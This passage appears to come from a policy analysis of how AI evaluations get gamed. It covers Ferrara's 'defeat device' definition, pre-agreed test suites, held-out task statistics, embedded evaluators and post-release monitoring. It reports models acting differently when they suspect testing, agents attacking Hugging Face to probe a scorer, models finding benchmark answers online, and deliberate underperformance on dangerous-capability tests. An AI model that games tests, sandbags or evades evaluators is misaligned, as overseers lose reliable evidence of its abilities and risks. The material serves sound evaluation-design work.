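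METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learnt to evade detection. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

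### Ferrara's proposal to call it a defeat device

In his unreviewed preprint, Ferrara proposes to call a model's different behaviour in tests a defeat device. His definition has three conditions:

- Some measurable property of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
- The model behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the model nor its operators have declared this.
- The model does better in tests than in ordinary use on the test's stated criterion.

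The definition deliberately leaves out intent, so it covers both a mechanism that a developer built and one that emerged in training. To apply it, Ferrara proposes keeping a task the same and varying one cue at a time, such as its format or who seems to be asking, to see which cue changes the model's behaviour. He has not yet tried this, and his paper contains no new experiments.

Ferrara's conditions for a defeat device cover too much. Suppose a model does worse on long, untidy requests than on short, tidy test questions. This meets his conditions, because length distinguishes the tests from ordinary use, the model's answers depend on it, and nobody has declared this. Ferrara wants to exclude such incidental differences on the grounds that no property of the input controls the behaviour, but length is a property that does. He also counts contamination as a defeat device, although a model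 that has memorised an answer will give it to any user who asks the same question.

The requirement of concealment is also awkward. Meta published figures on how Muse Spark's behaviour varied with its suspicion that it was being tested. If publishing them counts as disclosing the change, the model has no defeat device under that requirement, but publication didn't make its test results more reliable. Disclosing a defeat device doesn't make it legal under American emissions law.

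Ferrara chose the term partly because it implies a violation. That is a reason to use it cautiously. The law may require a purpose, as the English High Court held in 2026, and it is hard to say whose purpose a mechanism serves if nobody designed it. This would matter less under the EU court's broader reading, which looks at effects. Ferrara recognises that whether to extend a developer's liability to mechanisms it did not build is a substantial legal question, and leaves it to a later paper.

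The evidence so far also does not meet his third condition, a comparison with ordinary use. The experiments on Muse Spark and the Claude models, like those by OpenAI and Apollo, compared behaviour only within tests, at higher and lower levels of awareness of being tested. Volkswagen's critics, by contrast, could compare test results with emissions measured on the road.

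## AI evaluation suites agreed before the model is finished

A pre-agreed evaluation suite is a set of AI tests, thresholds and scoring rules that a developer and a reviewer agree on before the model is finished. The developer then has months to improve the model generally or prepare it for those particular tests. Keeping the whole suite secret would prevent the developer from preparing the model for the tests, but it would also slow the review and make mistakes in the tests harder to find. Some parts of a suite are much safer to share than others.

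### Why reviewers settle tests early

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers severe risks, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In that time reviewers have to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. If they started only when the model was ready, they would delay the release or have to leave out the tests that take longest to build.

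Agreeing the thresholds early also stops either side from choosing them to suit the result. Pass marks of 65 and 70 per cent may both seem reasonable beforehand, but once a model has scored 68, the developer would prefer 65.

Developers also need early results so they can fix problems found in testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. But developers also learn from this cycle which tasks the model failed. They can then repair the underlying weakness, or they can train the model on similar tasks and leave the weakness in place.

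The developer can also keep trying new versions of the model until one passes. Suppose the suite has 400 tasks and a pass mark of 80 per cent, and the model would solve 77 per cent of such tasks in the long run. It has about one chance in twelve of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 equally good versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 80 per cent. The real chance is lower because versions of the same model tend to solve the same tasks, but the reviewer should still ask how many versions the developer tried.

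### Tests where a low score is the pass

Developers want high scores on tests of coding or mathematics. They want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or answering questions about making biological agents, because a high score may lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. Gaming therefore raises scores on the first kind of test and lowers them on the second.

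A developer can get a low score by giving the model too little time or too few tools, or by testing a version that refuses to answer. The developer can also train the model to fail the known questions. Removing a hazardous subject from the training data is a real improvement if the model loses the whole skill, but it is tuning to the test if the model loses only what the test covers.

The EU code tries to prevent artificially low scores. Evaluators should test the model with the tools that users will have, and draw out at least as much capability as a likely misuser could. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code gives developers another reason to want low scores. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an already assessed model on quick benchmarks of general ability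 and of the risk in question. A company that wants to advertise its new model's general ability can't easily use this exemption.

Alignment tests can be gamed too. Companies report results on them, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

### What early knowledge of each part permits

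| Part of the suite | What the developer can do with early knowledge | What secrecy would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the results should support | Gather evidence for it, or press for a narrower claim | Nobody could say what a pass means |
| Threshold | Stop improving the model once it just passes | Either side could move it after the result |
| Domain | Work on the whole subject and neglect others | Developers would have less reason to prepare at all |
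| Task format | Train on thousands of tasks in the same format | Technical failures could look like lack of ability |
| Items | Teach the model the answers, or teach it to fail | The developer couldn't point out faulty tasks |
| Scoring code | Satisfy the checks without doing the task | Scoring errors would be harder to find |
| Test date | Postpone risky changes until afterwards | The developer's staff may not be ready to provide access |
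| Model version | Submit a specially prepared one | Very little, if the reviewer can choose from the versions in use |

The developer should know the claim, the threshold and the domain before the model is finished. If the claim is broad, working toward it mostly means making the model better or safer, which is what the reviewer wants. A vague claim gives a developer more room to game the evaluation than a claim agreed early. Cotra writes that AI companies don't normally make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute.

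Parties that agree a threshold in advance can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it if they haven't also agreed which results would show that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

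The EU code requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for improvements after the test. If the limit for a model is solving 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the developer might have to act at 15 per cent. A developer that knows this may stop at 14 per cent, but that still leaves some room for error.

A few example tasks are usually enough to show the developer the test format. The developer can use them to check that its model works with the reviewer's harness. This check matters most on dangerous-capability tests, where a technical failure looks like a pass. The reviewer can also announce a pool of topics wide enough that preparing for all of it is worthwhile, as Lazear's analysis of announced tests suggests.

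The test items and the scoring code are the parts most worth keeping secret. Even a model that never saw the items in training may find the answers during the test. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web. Blocking the Hugging Face website, which hosts many benchmarks, reduced their performance by about 15 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found information about later versions of the program in the program's stored history.

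It may be hard to keep the scoring code from the model, because developers also use their models to write and debug code. According to O'Brien, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each helped debug the systems used in their own evaluations. A reviewer who wants to keep the scoring code secret should therefore write and run it outside the developer's systems.

### What developers know under current rules

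#### The EU code

Companies can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, but they don't have to sign it. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and the chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15. A signatory must define measurable levels of capability, at least one of which its model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each level would require. It must complete this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release.

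The developer knows the thresholds because it wrote them. It can revise the thresholds later, but it has to record how and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office. It also knows its own tests. The code's examples of sound testing include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find test files in their training data and remove them.

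Outside evaluators have more protection. The developer needs their permission to store, analyse or train on their exchanges with its model during a test. But the code does not require evaluators to keep any tasks from the developer, so they could agree to show it the whole suite months ahead.

#### Government institutes

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release (Haven, 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*). Leading developers had made a similar pledge to the British institute in 2023, and by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had acted on it. Both arrangements were voluntary. Because the developer has to supply an unreleased model, it knows that a test is coming and roughly when.

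Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a programme that gave developers more control. Scale and the American institute would write tests together, and developers could take them voluntarily, use the results to improve their models before release and choose whether to share them with the institute. Scale compared the tests to college readiness tests. This arrangement helps developers find weaknesses, but it is a poor basis for a government decision because developers could improve their models until they did well and share only the good results.

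The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. O'Brien writes that the institute and private evaluators such as METR lack the time and access to test leading models rigorously.

#### Developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds. The public can see in advance what each company intends to do, but the company can change its framework. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development under certain conditions, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A threshold set in advance is much more binding if someone other than the developer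 has to agree to any change.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model during training and speak directly to staff. It also says there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

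The first such team, six people from METR, had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. They have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The redactions must fall within narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

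OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

An evaluator with this kind of access can look for tuning directly by asking whether anyone wrote training tasks to resemble the suite, how many versions the company tried and why it chose one of them. Outsiders examined Volkswagen's software in this way only after the scandal. But the METR team has no access to customer data, so it can't compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. Working in the same offices also makes it easier for the company's staff to learn what the evaluators plan to test. METR's team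 already keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The evaluators would need a similar barrier between their unpublished tests and the people who train the models.

### A worked example with held-out tasks

Suppose a developer has known 400 tasks for months, and the reviewer has held out another 100 of matched difficulty. The finished model solves 80 per cent of the known tasks and 68 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move this gap, is

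√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but the reviewer can't tell whether early knowledge made a trivial difference or a huge one. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 100 held-out tasks.

The number of held-out tasks needed depends on the question. Suppose both sides have agreed to ignore gaps of up to 5 points. If the measured gap stayed at exactly 12 points, about 250 held-out tasks would put the whole interval above 5. But the measured gap will probably change as tasks are added. If the true gap is 12 points, the reviewer needs nearly 1,000 held-out tasks for an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval will lie above 5.

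| Held-out tasks, with 400 known ones | 95 per cent interval if the gap is 12 points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 22 |
| 250 | 5 to 19 |
| 1,000 | 7 to 17 |

The 400 known tasks are a sample too, so even an unlimited number of held-out tasks could not reduce the margin below about 4 points either way.

The simplest way to match difficulty is to write all 500 tasks first and draw the 100 held-out tasks at random. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already accounts for. If the reviewer writes the held-out tasks later, the comparison also needs an older model whose developer saw neither set, and that model's results add their own random error.

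The parties should also agree beforehand which score counts. With a pass mark of 75 per cent, this model passes on the known tasks but fails on the held-out ones. The held-out score better estimates what the model can do with new tasks of this kind, although its interval, from 59 to 77 per cent, includes the pass mark.

On a dangerous-capability test, the reviewer should check whether the model scores lower on the known tasks than on the held-out ones. A model that solves 10 per cent of the known hacking tasks and 22 per cent of the held-out ones may have learnt to fail the known ones. But a model that recognises any hacking task and underperforms on it will do badly on both sets, so this comparison will not detect it.

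### Other remedies from cars and schools

Held-out tasks of the same type don't reveal practice on the format, so reviewers also need an audit evaluation that tests the same claim in a different format. If the suite consists of short hacking puzzles, the audit might ask the model to break into a copy of an ordinary office network. As with audit items in school exams, a lower score on the audit may only mean that the new task is harder, so reviewers again need a comparison model.

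Unannounced variations, like the small changes in MaxxBench, take less work. The reviewer can rename files, reorder instructions or replace one tool with an equivalent, as the EPA reserved the right to test cars under conditions it hadn't announced.

Testing the version that ships is harder for AI than for cars, because a developer can change a model, its standing instructions or the filters around it overnight, while a car's calibration may stay the same for years. A digital fingerprint of the model's files can show that they haven't changed, but it doesn't cover the instructions and filters unless the reviewer records those too. Under the EU code, a developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model on the market must complete a new risk assessment before offering the changed version. The developer has to judge which changes are material.

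Developers could also disclose what they did to prepare a model specifically for the tests, as American carmakers must disclose auxiliary emission control devices. The disclosure would list training tasks written to resemble the suite, instructions used only in tests, and the number of versions tried. This would cover deliberate preparation. Carmakers know what their engineers programmed, but a developer may not know that training has taught a model to recognise tests, so it would have to check for this and publish the results.

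A model may recognise a new test, even one kept from its developer, because the test resembles others described in its training data. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists possible mitigations, including making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. The second gives reviewers another reason to publish less, since an article explaining a test to the public may end up in the next model's training data.

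#### Monitoring after release

Fuel meters record how much fuel a car uses on every trip. AI has no comparable meter, because a model has thousands of uses and no single quantity measures how well or how safely it behaves. Much of that use is also private. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about behaviour outside the test setting.

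Monitoring can still detect failures that are too rare for any test. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a suite of 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about ten cases daily, which monitoring would catch only if someone could recognise them. But monitoring detects harm only after it happens, which is too late if the model has helped someone make a biological weapon.

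The EU code requires developers to monitor their models after release and give outside evaluators free access for further testing. Developers may delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, with rare exceptions. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company updates its rules and detection tools as it learns how people use its models. O'Brien cites a NIST report that found broad agreement on the need for monitoring but few established methods.

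#### Penalties

Penalties are appropriate when a developer lies about which version the reviewer tested or what went into the training data. They are much harder to apply when a developer tunes a model to the known tasks, because the developer can usually say that it was improving the model. An automatic correction, like the one the EU plans to base on cars' fuel meters, works without anyone having to decide why the developer tuned the model. If the suite's rules make the score on held-out tasks the official one, the developer gains nothing by tuning to the known tasks.

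### Objections to keeping tasks back

Changing the tests makes results hard to compare, an objection also raised about school exams. Reviewers can keep a public set of tasks for tracking progress and reuse some held-out tasks across several models, but each reuse increases the risk that those tasks will leak.

Developers can also fairly complain that they cannot contest tasks they haven't seen, some of which may be broken, as in SWE-bench Pro. If 10 of the 100 held-out tasks in the worked example were impossible and all the known ones were sound, the model would have solved 68 of the 90 solvable held-out tasks, or 76 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to about 4. Independent experts should therefore check the held-out tasks before the test, and the developer should be able to see and dispute them afterwards. The reviewer needs new tasks once the developer has seen the old ones.

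Secret test tasks may still leak. Evaluators often have to run a model on the developer's computers, so every task passes through those machines. The EU code bans storing that material, but evaluators have to trust the developer to comply unless they can check the logs. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, and those who do would bring their knowledge of the tests with them.

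Good held-out tasks are also expensive. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to write and check each one, 1,000 tasks cost $1 million, and the reviewer has to keep replacing them. Many evaluators are small organisations that could not afford this, though large developers easily could. Anthropic and Accenture, for example, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

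If the developer pays, the evaluator has a reason to please it. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud. An AI evaluator hoping for another contract could help its client more discreetly by hinting at what the next test will contain. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.
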